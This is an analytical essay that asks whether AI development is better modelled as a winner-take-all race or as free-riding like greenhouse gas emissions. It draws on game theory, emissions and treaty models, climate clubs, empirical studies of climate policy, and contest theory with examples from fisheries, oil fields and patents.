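# Winner-take-all prizes and the difference between AI racing and free-riding on emissions cuts

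## The claim that AI developers race while emitters free-ride

In a collective action problem, every member of a group would be better off if all of them contributed, or all held back, but each has an interest in doing the opposite. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is the textbook case. Writers on AI policy disagree about whether slowing the development of advanced AI is another. In both cases the danger crosses borders, and whoever shows restraint bears the burden alone. But a country that burns coal gets cheap power however much coal its neighbours burn, whereas a company or government that builds advanced AI may believe it is competing for a prize that only the first to succeed will win. On that view, emitters free-ride while AI developers race, and lessons from climate treaties may be a poor guide to AI.

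In 2026 the question became practical. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that leaders of American labs increasingly thought a slowdown might be necessary, but each felt unable to slow down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The heads of several rival firms soon agreed (Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing at all costs "seems absurd" given the stakes (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Still, nobody wanted to go first.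 Countries have shown a similar reluctance to cut emissions for decades, and the dispute is over whether they have the same reason.

### Three published comparisons

In *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem* (2023), the philosopher Tim Juvshik says he thinks AI developers and greenhouse gas emitters fail to hold back for much the same reason, which is that each can benefit from the restraint of others. He was responding to an open letter of March 2023, in which Elon Musk and thousands of others asked AI labs to pause the training of systems stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, for at least six months. Juvshik doubts that goodwill would bring about such a pause. He gives the example of a city subway that everyone wants but each resident would rather ride without paying. A company that kept training through the pause would likewise benefit later from the safer and more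 transparent AI made possible by the companies that stopped. He calls climate change "a particularly close parallel" because neither greenhouse gases nor the risks of AI stay in the country they come from. The United States and India could keep emitting and still benefit from cuts by the European Union and China, just as China and Japan could continue their own AI programmes if the United States regulated AI. He recommends enforceable rules in both cases.

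Free-riding, then, is enjoying a benefit that others pay for while not paying oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions that together create the temptation. What each member receives depends mainly on what the others contribute; contributing is likely to cost a member more than it brings back to that member; and one member's choice has little effect on what the others do. The contribution can consist in holding back, as with pollution, and the encyclopedia counts climate change as a free-rider problem among nations. (Among individuals it does not, since the old and rich who emit today mostly leave the costs to people who are young, poor or not yet born.)

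In economics, an externality is a harm or benefit to others that the actor does not take into account. In a commons model, each actor gains privately from an act whose harm spreads over everyone. The usual example is the shared pasture in Garrett Hardin's 1968 article "The Tragedy of the Commons". Each herdsman keeps all the income from an extra cow but bears only a fraction of the damage it does to the grass, so the herdsmen keep adding cows until the pasture fails.

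Juvshik's article describes a second motive, which he does not separate from the first. Companies that ignored a pause would profit by getting ahead in what he calls the AI arms race. A fare-dodger on the subway, by contrast, wants the trains to run but does not care whether he reaches the platform before the other passengers.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes the opposite view in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay about the approach of superintelligence (AI much smarter than people). He calls the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful", because Washington and Beijing would both expect a lead of a few months to settle who dominates whom. In a parenthesis, he asks how the climate treaties have gone, when climate seems "a dramatically easier problem". He doesn't explain the contrast there, but presumably a country that cheats on a climate treaty gets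 somewhat cheaper energy, while one that cheats on an AI treaty might get lasting power over everybody who complied. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, quotes the remark as typical of how people explain why AI development cannot stop, alongside a more recent line from the commentator Hunter Ash: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button."

The essay *Why AGI is not like climate change*, posted in July 2025 under the name act65, uses some game theory to argue that cooperation gets easier with time on climate but not on AI.

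### The games

Game theorists describe a situation by listing what each player can do and how much each player values every combination of choices. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, where no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Suppose two friends have agreed to meet at "the cathedral" in a city that has two cathedrals, and they cannot reach each other. Meeting is worth 1 to each and missing each other is worth 0. In this table and the ones below, the first number in each cell is the payoff to "you" and the second is the payoff to the other side.

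| | Friend goes to St Patrick's | Friend goes to St Brendan's |
|---|---|---|
| **You go to St Patrick's** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **You go to St Brendan's** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game has two Nash equilibria, one at each cathedral. If both friends are heading to St Patrick's, neither does better by going to the other cathedral alone.

Equilibria can also be bad for everyone in them. The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which defecting is best whatever the other does, though both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), revised in 2025, names the four payoffs. T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects alone, and R, the reward, to each player when both cooperate. P, the punishment, goes to each when both defect, and S, the sucker's payoff, to a player who cooperates alone. Any game in which T > R > P > S is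 a prisoner's dilemma. act65 uses these numbers for climate policy in the short run, where 4 is a player's best outcome and 1 the worst:

| | Others cut emissions | Others pollute |
|---|---|---|
| **You cut emissions** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **You pollute** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Polluting gets you 4 instead of 3 if the other side cuts emissions, and 2 instead of 1 if it pollutes. So both sides pollute and get 2 each, which is the only equilibrium, although each would get 3 if both cut.

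In a stag hunt, cooperating is best if the other cooperates and defecting is best if the other defects, so trust decides the outcome. The name comes from a passage in Rousseau: two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Formally, R is now the highest payoff and S is still the lowest. Here are act65's numbers for climate policy in the long run:

| | Others cut emissions | Others pollute |
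|---|---|---|
| **You cut emissions** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **You pollute** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only change is that T and R have swapped places, which creates a second equilibrium at 4, 4, where a country that expects the others to cut has no reason to cheat. The old equilibrium at 2, 2 remains, and fear can keep the players in it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the story, a share of the stag is worth 4, a hare 3, and waiting for a partner who doesn't come 0. A hunter who thinks his partner is as likely to come as not can expect 2 from going after the stag and 3 from going after the hare, so he goes after the hare.

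act65's thesis is that climate politics moves from the first of these climate tables to the second. The damage builds up where everyone can see it, and it eats into what a polluter gains by polluting. Governments also deal with each other over and over, so they can punish a cheat. The essay finds nothing comparable for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. AI capability does not wear out with use, and the leader's advantage may compound. There may be only one round, if whoever gets there first can lock in the result. And a rival cannot see how far ahead a lab is, or how careless. The temptation to defect alone therefore stays at 4 however long the players wait.

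The two players' payoffs in act65's table for AGI are the same as in the short-run climate table, and both games are prisoner's dilemmas. People on every side of this debate call AI a prisoner's dilemma, but that doesn't settle whether developers are racing or free-riding, because the payoff for defecting while the other player cooperates (T) exceeds the payoff for mutual cooperation (R) whether a country pollutes to save money or a lab rushes to beat its rival.

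The philosopher Philip Pettit's distinction between free riders and "foul dealers", reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is closer to what Aschenbrenner seems to have in mind. A free rider shares in the benefit without contributing. A foul dealer exploits others' cooperation and leaves them worse off than if nobody had cooperated. In Pettit's example, everyone but one disarms, and the holdout can subjugate the rest, who would have been safer had they all stayed armed. This difference doesn't show up in the two-player tables, because the lone cooperator in any two-player prisoner's dilemma does worse than under mutual defection, but it does in larger groups. A small country that keeps burning coal barely changes the climate for the countries that stopped, whereas an AI developer that keeps working during a pause could, if the prize is real, end up in command of the developers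 that paused.

### The argument in four steps

Neither Aschenbrenner nor act65 sets the reasoning out step by step. It needs two terms. A contest is a competition in which each actor's effort raises its own chance of a prize and lowers the others' chances. A winner-take-all prize goes whole to one contestant and leaves the rest with little or nothing. The argument is then:

1. An emitter gains from each extra tonne it emits, whether or not it out-emits others.
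2. A contest for a winner-take-all prize gives the contestants different incentives.
3. AI developers face such a prize, or believe they do.
4. So race models describe AI better than commons models.

Any one of the first three claims can be false while the other two are true, and the fourth may not follow even if all three are true.

Premise 1, which concerns only emitters, would be false if emitting were partly a competition for relative position. For example, a steelmaker that burns cheap coal might profit mostly by winning orders away from cleaner competitors, so its gain would depend on their emissions as well as its own. Climate would then look more like a race, and the contrast with AI would shrink even if we had learned nothing new about AI.

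Premise 2 concerns contests in general, so one can examine it theoretically. One objection is that an AI contest may end in a disaster that ruins the winner along with the losers. act65 raises this as the best objection to the essay's own thesis. The lone defector gets the payoff of 4 only if its AI stays under control, and haste makes that less likely. If this lowers the defector's expected payoff enough, the game moves back towards a stag hunt. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches the same conclusion by assigning a probability to loss of control. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma, which it takes to be a central tenet of those who want to race. Conversely, racing may not need a winner-take-all prize. Fudenberg and Koh's model has two firms and no finish line. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does, and they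 still race when the risk of disaster is low.

Premise 3 is the one people argue about in public. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) gives the usual argument for it, that firms competing over productivity keep roughly proportional positions, whereas the first to achieve advanced AI might capture whole markets or strategic dominance. According to the same paper, this could be wrong if several developers arrive at about the same time, or if spying and independent discovery make a monopoly impossible. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), argue that "AI race" is a misnomer because a race needs some resource that the parties compete to reach first and cannot both enjoy. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, deny that the United States and China are in a race at all.

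The words "or believe they do" make the premise much harder to refute. act65 points out that claims about the prize can drive the game even if they are false, as long as the people deciding whether to build believe them. In a mathematical model of the AGI race from the US think tank RAND, each side likewise weighs the perceived benefits of moving first against the perceived risks. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), worry about a winner's decisive advantage could by itself lead otherwise responsible actors to cut corners. But evidence can change beliefs, so a premise that rests on them is less permanent, and this is where act65 looks for a way out.

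Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not automatically follow, because a developer can race and free-ride at once. In Juvshik's example, a company that keeps training through a pause gains a lead, shares in the safety that others provide by pausing, and exposes everyone to the risk. Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum, in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), treat dangerous AI races as one kind of collective action problem, so in their view the two descriptions are compatible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes competitive pressure, which undermines safety directly, from free-riding on other people's safety work, which means that too little of it gets done. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft paper on technology races between states, cites a long literature in which externalities and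 competition both lead to greater risk-taking, and adds that together they can produce a race to the bottom. If both are at work in AI, which model describes it better depends on how much of a developer's haste comes from wanting the prize and how much from ignoring other people's losses.

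## Why emitters free-ride

Under Premise 1, an emitter gains from each extra tonne it emits, whether or not it emits more than others. Economists assume this in their standard model of emissions, which can be solved by hand.

### The emissions game

There are N identical countries, and each chooses how much to emit, e. Emissions bring a country a private benefit b(e), such as cheap power and the industry that runs on it. Each further unit adds less benefit than the one before. Every unit that anyone emits does damage d to every country, so a country's payoff is

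b(its own emissions) − d × (the emissions of all N countries added together).

A country that emits one more unit gains b'(e), the slope of the benefit curve at that point, and suffers damage d. It therefore keeps emitting until b'(e) = d, and because every country reasons the same way, this is the Nash equilibrium. But the extra unit also does damage d to each of the other N − 1 countries, and the emitter ignores this externality of (N − 1)d per unit. A planner maximizing total payoff would count all the damage and stop every country where b'(e) = Nd.

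Suppose ten countries each get a benefit of 10e − e²/2 from emitting e units, and each unit does 0.5 of damage to every country. The slope of the benefit curve is 10 − e, so a country that ignored the climate would emit 10. In equilibrium, each country weighs only the damage to itself, so 10 − e = 0.5 and it emits 9.5. Its benefit is 49.875 and its damage from the world's 95 units is 47.5, which leaves it with 2.375. At the joint optimum, the slope equals the damage to all ten countries, so 10 − e = 5 and each emits 5. Each country's benefit falls to 37.5 but its damage falls to 25, which leaves it with 12.5, more than five times as much.

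Here is what you would get as one of the ten:

| | The other nine emit 5 each | The other nine emit 9.5 each |
|---|---|---|
| **You emit 5** | 12.5 | −7.75 |
| **You emit 9.5** | 22.625 | 2.375 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with ten countries. If one country alone cuts its emissions from 9.5 to 5, it gives up 12.375 of benefit and avoids only 2.25 of damage, a net loss of 10.125. The other nine countries each gain 2.25, a total of 20.25, so the cut benefits the world overall but hurts the country that makes it.

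Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, uses a very similar model to derive a general rule that countries acting alone set a carbon price (a charge per ton of carbon dioxide) equal to the efficient price times their share of the world economy. With ten equal countries, that is 10 percent of the efficient price. This matches the example, where each country cuts 0.5 from the 10 it would otherwise emit, when it should cut 5. For real countries, which differ in size, Nordhaus estimates that the world's uncoordinated effort is about 12 percent of the efficient level.

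The gain from emitting rises continuously, so no single extra unit turns a loser into a winner. A country therefore loses little by modest restraint. If it cuts its emissions from 9.5 to 9, it loses only 0.125, while the other nine countries gain 2.25 in total.

Your payoff depends on your own emissions and the world total, not on how your emissions rank against those of others. You want others to emit less, but you have no reason to want them to emit less than you do.

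And one country's cut always does some good, since every unit it gives up spares each country 0.5 whatever the rest are doing. This is why the holdout in this game is a free rider and not one of Pettit's foul dealers. If nine countries emit 5 and the tenth emits 9.5, the nine get 10.25 each, far better than the 2.375 they would get if nobody cooperated. Six countries cutting to 5 are enough to leave the six better off than in the equilibrium. (A threshold beyond which damage suddenly becomes catastrophic would change this, and some laboratory games include one.)

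### When one country cuts, others may emit more

In the example, the other nine do not react when one emitter cuts, because 9.5 is their best choice whatever anyone else does. Their best choice stays the same because each unit emitted does the same damage, however much is emitted in total. Nordhaus makes the same assumption and defends it for short periods on the grounds that damage depends on the stock of carbon dioxide in the air, which a few years' emissions change only slightly.

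Over longer periods, each extra unit of emissions may do more harm the more has already been emitted. One country's cut then makes a unit emitted elsewhere less harmful, so the other countries' best choice is to emit more. Suppose that damage per unit rises in proportion to total emissions and equals 0.5 at the old equilibrium. If one country cuts its emissions to 5, each of the others raises its own from 9.5 to about 9.52. Together they undo a little under a twentieth of the cut. They would undo more if damage per unit rose more steeply.

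One country's cuts can also raise emissions elsewhere through markets, an effect economists call leakage. When one country burns less coal and oil, fuel gets cheaper and other countries buy more of it. Factories may also move to places with laxer rules, or lose orders to competitors there. This is where the climate problem most resembles a race, as with the steelmaker who undercuts cleaner rivals. But the steelmaker wins only some extra orders, which its rivals can win back.

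### Why treaties stay small or shallow

The ten countries could sign a treaty to emit 5 each. No world court can force them to keep it, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) concludes that such treaties can achieve little when many countries share the resource.

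A text from the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, works through a version of the model with ten countries. Its payoffs are exactly 1,600 times those in the example above, so we can use the same ten countries here. Treaty members choose the emissions that maximise their joint payoff, while each outsider maximises its own. In a treaty with k members, each member takes into account the damage to all k countries, so it emits until 10 − e = 0.5k.

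| Members | Each member emits | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider | World total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 2.375 | 23.75 |
| 2 | 9 | 2.5 | 2.875 | 28 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 2.875 | 3.875 | 35.75 |
| 4 | 8 | 3.5 | 5.375 | 46.25 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 10.375 | 20.375 | 113.75 |
| 10 | 5 | 12.5 | – | 125 |

Two countries gain by forming a treaty. A third country gets a payoff of 2.875 whether it joins or stays out, and the model assumes that it joins. A fourth country would get 3.5 if it joined but 3.875 if it didn't, so it stays out. The treaty therefore has only three members and achieves about an eighth of the gain from full cooperation.

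The members do punish a country that leaves. If one quits the full treaty, the remaining nine count the damage to nine countries instead of ten, so each raises its emissions from 5 to 5.5. The leaver loses 2.25 from this but still comes out 7.875 ahead. A threat by all nine to go back to 9.5 would be enough to keep it in, but they would badly hurt themselves by carrying it out, so the leaver has little reason to believe it.

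The size of a stable treaty depends on the benefit and damage curves assumed. In the FAO text, it can range from no members to all N countries, but when there are many countries, a large treaty forms only if full cooperation would be hardly better than no cooperation. Nordhaus calls this the "small coalition paradox". *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade*, a 2013 working paper, finds that trade in fuel and other goods can make stable treaties significantly larger, though a treaty with many signatories may still make only small cuts.

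act65 counts on repeated dealings between governments to make cooperation easier. But one of the two models in Barrett's article is a game repeated without end, in which countries can renegotiate after someone cheats, and it yields the same pessimistic result. Punishing one cheat among many by wrecking the climate hurts everyone who does the punishing. I would therefore expect repeated dealings to help two or three large emitters more than they help two hundred countries.

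### Climate clubs

Nordhaus proposes punishing free-riders through trade instead. Members of a climate club would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a flat tariff on everything they import from non-members. The tariff makes staying out expensive. It also brings the members money, because a large buyer that taxes imports can push down the price it pays for them, so members have no reason to avoid imposing it.

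He estimates how this would affect the United States if the other high-income countries had joined and the carbon price were $25 a ton. Without a tariff, joining would cost the country $8.2 billion a year, because it would spend $11.9 billion on cuts and would get most of the reduction in damage even if it stayed out. With a 4 percent tariff on outsiders, joining would leave it $44.1 billion a year better off than staying out.

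Nordhaus then ran 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff through a model of 15 regions. With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $25 a ton, a 3 percent tariff was enough to capture all the gains from cooperation, and at $50 a 5 percent tariff captured nearly all of them. At $100, some regions stayed out even when facing a 10 percent tariff. The club is therefore less effective at securing deep emissions cuts than moderate ones.

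These results depend heavily on the assumption that outsiders do not retaliate with tariffs of their own. In the model, the United States would gain $23 billion a year from a 2 percent tariff even as the club's only member, which is hard to imagine if other countries retaliated. Nordhaus would amend trade law to forbid retaliation. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, find that tying trade to climate produces at best a coordination game, like the one with the two friends and the two cathedrals.

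According to the article *Earth stewardship*, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, succeeded partly because its members threatened to restrict trade with countries that stayed out.

### Do the data look like free-riding?

*The Strategic Dynamics of the Anthropocene* (Banihashemi, Storm and Barfuss, 2026) fits ten versions of a model to annual global emissions from 1850 to 2022 to find which game best explains them. In the model, two blocs of countries repeatedly choose between cooperating and defecting, and gradually do more of whichever has given them better results. More defection means more carbon dioxide.

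The versions differ in two quantities, which the paper calls greed and fear. Greed is what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator (T − R), and fear is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector (P − S). If both are positive, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If only fear is positive, it is a stag hunt. If only greed is positive, it is Chicken, in which each player wants to exploit a cooperator but would rather cooperate alone than have both defect. If neither is positive, it is Harmony, where cooperating is always best. A fifth version is a prisoner's dilemma in which greed and fear are equal. The researchers fitted each version once with identical blocs and once with blocs that could differ.

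The scores below measure how well each model predicts years left out of the fit, and higher is better.

| Game | Identical blocs | Different blocs |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 151.7 | 158.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, greed equal to fear | 150.7 | 155.9 |
| Chicken | 151.7 | no single solution |
| Stag hunt | −45.4 | 76.6 |
| Harmony | −268.2 | −268.5 |

Banihashemi and colleagues conclude that climate change is more likely a free-riding problem than a coordination problem. In their best model, the bloc responsible for 79 percent of emissions defects mainly out of greed, and the smaller bloc mainly out of fear. They liken these blocs to the rich and poor halves of the world, although they used no data on individual countries.

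The choice between the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken is less clear than the headline result suggests. The two games score equally when the blocs are identical. When the blocs differ, the Chicken model has two equally likely solutions, which score 159.3 and 199.2. Both beat the best prisoner's dilemma model, but the researchers set them aside because they had to give the model extra information to obtain them. The successful models all include greed, which is the temptation to free-ride.

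I think even this claims more than the data support. The best model starts in 1850 with both blocs cooperating more than 98 percent of the time, and it treats the whole rise in emissions since then as countries learning to defect. But emissions were low in 1850 because there was very little industry, not because anyone was holding back for the sake of the climate. The set-up also puts the losing games at a heavy disadvantage. In Harmony the players always drift towards cooperation, so emissions can only fall, and a stag hunt that begins with nearly everyone cooperating tends to stay that way. Almost any long industrial boom would have favoured the games with greed in them. The exercise also can't test act65's idea that climate is turning into a stag hunt, because it holds the payoffs fixed for all 173 years.

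### The case for domestic conflict

World totals also cannot show whether any government considers what other governments do. *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), by Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger, argues that governments mostly don't, and that climate policy results from domestic fights over who pays. Coal regions and coal-dependent industries stand to lose from a carbon price, other groups stand to gain, and policy follows whichever side is winning. The paper reasons that if free-riding were the main obstacle, countries would match their efforts to those of others, and would do nothing until a treaty restrained free riders. Its review of states' policies supported neither prediction.

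Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, replied that the standard models make neither prediction, so the test is not evidence for or against free-riding. The worked example supports this. Each country's best choice is 9.5 whatever the others do, so there is no matching. And 9.5 is less than 10, so every country cuts a little without any treaty. Free-riding means that the cuts are too small, and detecting it requires knowing how large they should be. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) responded in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*. They have a point about the burden of proof, since a theory that fits both action and inaction needs other evidence to support it.

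Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, tested a more specific prediction, that countries do less when others do more. In data covering 199 countries and the European Union since 1990, countries instead tended to pass more climate laws in the year after others had passed more. Melnick also examined how other governments responded to American elections. If they were free-riding on the United States, they should have passed more climate laws after Donald Trump's victory in 2016 and fewer after Joe Biden's in 2020. Their lawmaking did not change detectably after Trump's victory. After Biden's, the chance that a country would adopt a climate law in a given month rose by about 7 percentage points, from a typical level of around 12 percent.

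Melnick suggests that governments learn from each other whether green policies are worthwhile. Cheaper solar panels or a new treaty could also have influenced many countries at once, and he presents the correlations as a check on the usual assumptions, not as proof of cause. He also treats whether countries react to each other as a separate question from whether they do too little. His results therefore count against the version of the model in which others undo a country's cuts, but have little bearing on the constant-damage version, with its 9.5 units each.

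In experiments in ten large emitting countries, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger found that a government's unconditional pledge raised support for ambitious policy abroad, but a pledge conditional on other countries acting did not (*Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*).

Banihashemi and colleagues think the two accounts are compatible, and that free-riding incentives take effect through domestic conflict. They may be right, but their view makes the free-riding account very hard to disprove. The comparison with AI depends less on which account is right than one might expect. A government that keeps its coal plants open to save miners' jobs gets the jobs whatever other countries burn, just as a free rider gets its cheap power. Leakage aside, premise 1 holds on either account, because neither kind of government is trying to come first.

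## What a winner-take-all prize is and how it changes incentives

Premise 2 holds that competing for a winner-take-all prize gives contestants incentives that an emitter doesn't have. Whether this is true depends on the kind of prize. People who call AI development a race tend to picture something like an Olympic gold medal. Only one runner gets it, it goes to whoever finishes first, and nobody can win it from them later. Many real prizes have only some of these properties, and each property affects behaviour differently.

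### Four properties of a prize

A prize is rival if one contestant's gain is another's loss. Passengers are a rival prize for taxi drivers, because a passenger who takes one cab can't take another. The cheap power in the emissions game isn't rival, because a country can burn its own coal without reducing how much its neighbours have.

A prize is indivisible if only one contestant can hold it. The American presidency is both rival and indivisible, whereas taxi firms can split a city's passengers in any proportion.

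Some prizes go to whoever arrives first, and order of arrival can matter even when there are many winners. In the Oklahoma land run of 1889, settlers raced each other to claim plots, although there was land for thousands of them. A presidential election has one winner, but a candidate doesn't win by finishing the campaign early.

Finally, a prize is durable if the winner keeps it for a long time and the losers get no second chance. A settler could keep a farm for life, but a president has to win again after four years.

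A prize only has to be rival and indivisible to be winner-take-all. The prize Aschenbrenner has in mind would have all four properties, so he could be wrong about any of them.

### Fishing derbies, oil fields and patents

Until 1995, Alaskan halibut boats competed in short, frantic seasons called derbies. A joint American and Canadian commission limited each year's catch, and a boat could keep whatever it landed until the fleet reached the limit and the season closed. According to the commission's own account, IPHC (1993), the American fleet needed steadily fewer days to reach the limit as more vessels joined and became more efficient. In the last years of the system, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *United States Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fixed Gear Individual Fishing Quota Program*, the boats landed the whole limit of about 43 million pounds in a few days. Alaska's fisheries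 entry commission, CFEC, adds that the short openings were sometimes dangerous, especially for small vessels in bad weather.

Halibut boats raced only because the fish went to whoever caught them first. Halibut are rival, since two boats can't catch the same fish, but they are easy to divide. The prize was not durable either, because a skipper who did badly one year could try again the next. In 1995, managers gave fishermen individual quotas, which are shares of the catch limit that the holder can catch at any time in a much longer season. The commission's report for that year, IPHC (1995), associates the new programme with longer seasons, calmer openings and higher prices. The quotas removed the reward for speed, although the fish were as rival and as divisible as before.

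A fishery is also a standard example of a commons, like Hardin's pasture. The catch limit dealt with overfishing, but managers did not divide it among the boats, so the boats raced for shares of it. The Environmental Defense Fund says that stricter fishing rules only made the race worse. So a commons can contain a race, and showing that AI developers are racing does not show that the commons model is wrong.

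The same thing could happen with emissions if governments agreed on a global limit on carbon dioxide emissions and let every country emit until the limit was reached. Countries would then have a reason to burn their coal quickly. They have no such reason now, because one country's emissions don't reduce how much another is allowed to emit.

Oil fields that lie under several properties have produced similar races. Under the rule of capture, which American courts adopted in the nineteenth century, oil belongs to whoever brings it to the surface, even if it has seeped across from under a neighbour's land. A landowner who waits loses oil to the neighbour who drills, so both drill more wells than the field needs. Pumping too fast also lowers the underground pressure, which can shrink the prize by stranding oil that slower production would have recovered. Unlike halibut, the oil doesn't replenish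 itself. The usual remedy is to put the whole field under one operator and pay each owner a share of the proceeds, which removes the reward for speed much as the fishing quotas did.

Patents come closest to the gold medal. One applicant gets the right to exclude everyone else from using an invention, usually for twenty years from the date of filing. The holder can sell licences, so rivals may still share the money by agreement. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) point out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a patent does not generally stop imitation, though payoffs typically still differ sharply depending on who discovers first. The law article *Publish or Perish* criticises economists for assuming that the loser of a patent race simply gives up. A firm that expects to lose can publish its findings, and since a patent requires something new, the publication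 may prevent the leader from getting one, in which case nobody wins the prize.

| | Rival | Indivisible | Goes to the first to arrive | Durable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Halibut before 1995** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Shared oil field** | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Patent** | Yes | Yes, apart from licences | Yes | For about twenty years |
| **Presidency** | Yes | Yes | No | For four years |
| **Cheap power from emitting** | No | No | No | No |

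Fishermen and oil drillers raced hard for prizes that many of them could share. Some AI developers might therefore race even if several could win, provided that those who arrived early got more.

### How much contestants spend

The standard mathematical model of a contest comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who published it in 1980. Each of n contestants spends some effort x, which we can measure in the same units as the prize. Losers don't get their effort back. A contestant's chance of winning is

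x^r ÷ (the sum of x^r over all n contestants).

If the prize is worth V, the expected payoff is V times this chance, minus x.

The exponent r measures how strongly effort determines who wins. If r is 0, effort makes no difference and the winner is random. If r is 1, the contest is like a raffle in which each unit of effort is one ticket. A contestant who puts in twice as much effort as a single rival wins 67 percent of the time when r is 1, 80 percent when r is 2, and 99.9 percent when r is 10. In the limit where r is infinite, the contestant who puts in the most effort always wins. Economists call this case an all-pay auction, because everyone pays their bid but only the highest bidder gets anything.

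To find the equilibrium, suppose that all the contestants spend the same amount, so each has a 1/n chance. If one of them spends 1 percent more, its chance rises by r(n − 1)/n percent. This increases its expected winnings by 1 percent of rV(n − 1)/n², while the extra effort costs it 1 percent of x. It has no reason to change its effort when the two are equal, which gives

x = rV(n − 1)/n².

Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, derives this formula for values of r up to 1, and Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, show that with two contestants it holds up to 2. Here is what it gives for a prize of 100:

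| Contestants | r | Effort by each | Total effort | Expected payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 50 | 100 | 0 |

When r = 1, two contestants together spend half the value of the prize trying to win it. With ten contestants, each spends less because its chances are worse, but together they spend 90 percent of the prize's value. In a more decisive contest, with r = 2, two contestants spend all of it. If the prize is worth 100, each spends 50 for an even chance of winning, so on average they gain nothing by competing. Economists call this full rent dissipation.

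Contestants' combined effort can be worth nearly as much as the prize, even when there are few of them and the contest is not very decisive. According to *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018), a small number of contestants is enough if they move one after another and can see earlier moves.

For r = 3, the formula gives spending of 75 by each of two contestants, or 150 in total for a prize of 100. This is not an equilibrium, although Tullock and others took it seriously as a possible outcome. Each contestant would expect to lose 25 and would do better by spending nothing. But if one spent nothing, the other would cut its spending to almost nothing, and the first would then want to compete again. No fixed level of spending is stable, so in equilibrium the contestants choose how much to spend at random. Baye and colleagues prove that the contestants' total spending never exceeds the prize on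 average. They also use this to explain an earlier experiment with r = 3 and a prize of $8. The formula predicted that subjects would spend $6 each, but they spent an average of $3.34 each, or 84 percent of the prize together.

*From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives the general rule that n contestants expect to gain nothing once r reaches n/(n − 1). This threshold is 2 for two contestants and about 1.1 for ten.

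A prize that lasts longer has a higher V. If holding the prize is worth the same amount each year, one that lasts ten years is worth about ten times as much as one that lasts a year (ignoring interest), and contestants spend ten times as much on it. If contestants compete on speed, r measures how much arriving first matters.

The formula applies whether or not the prize can be divided because, as Corchón notes, the chance of winning can equally well stand for a share of the prize. A contestant who cares only about the average result values a quarter of the prize as much as a one-in-four chance of all of it, so spends the same either way. Two taxi firms that divide the passengers in proportion to their advertising would advertise just as much if the whole market went to one of them in a raffle, with odds in the same proportion.

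This equivalence doesn't hold if the contestants care about more than averages. For example, a government might value the first half of a technological lead, which protects it from being dominated, more than the second half. *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests* (Dickson et al., 2022) compares sharing contests with winner-take-all contests and finds that diminishing value of this kind strongly affects how much contestants spend. But indivisibility alone doesn't make people race harder. When someone says that AI is dangerous because "the winner takes all", the danger may come from how much is at stake or how little it takes to win.

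More decisive contests don't always produce more effort. In the model from *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026), total effort rises as the contest becomes more competitive, up to an intermediate point, and then falls.

### Patent races

Tullock's contest happens all at once, but in a real race, contestants can see at least roughly who is ahead and adjust their effort. Economists have studied this mostly in patent races, starting with a model in which nobody can get ahead.

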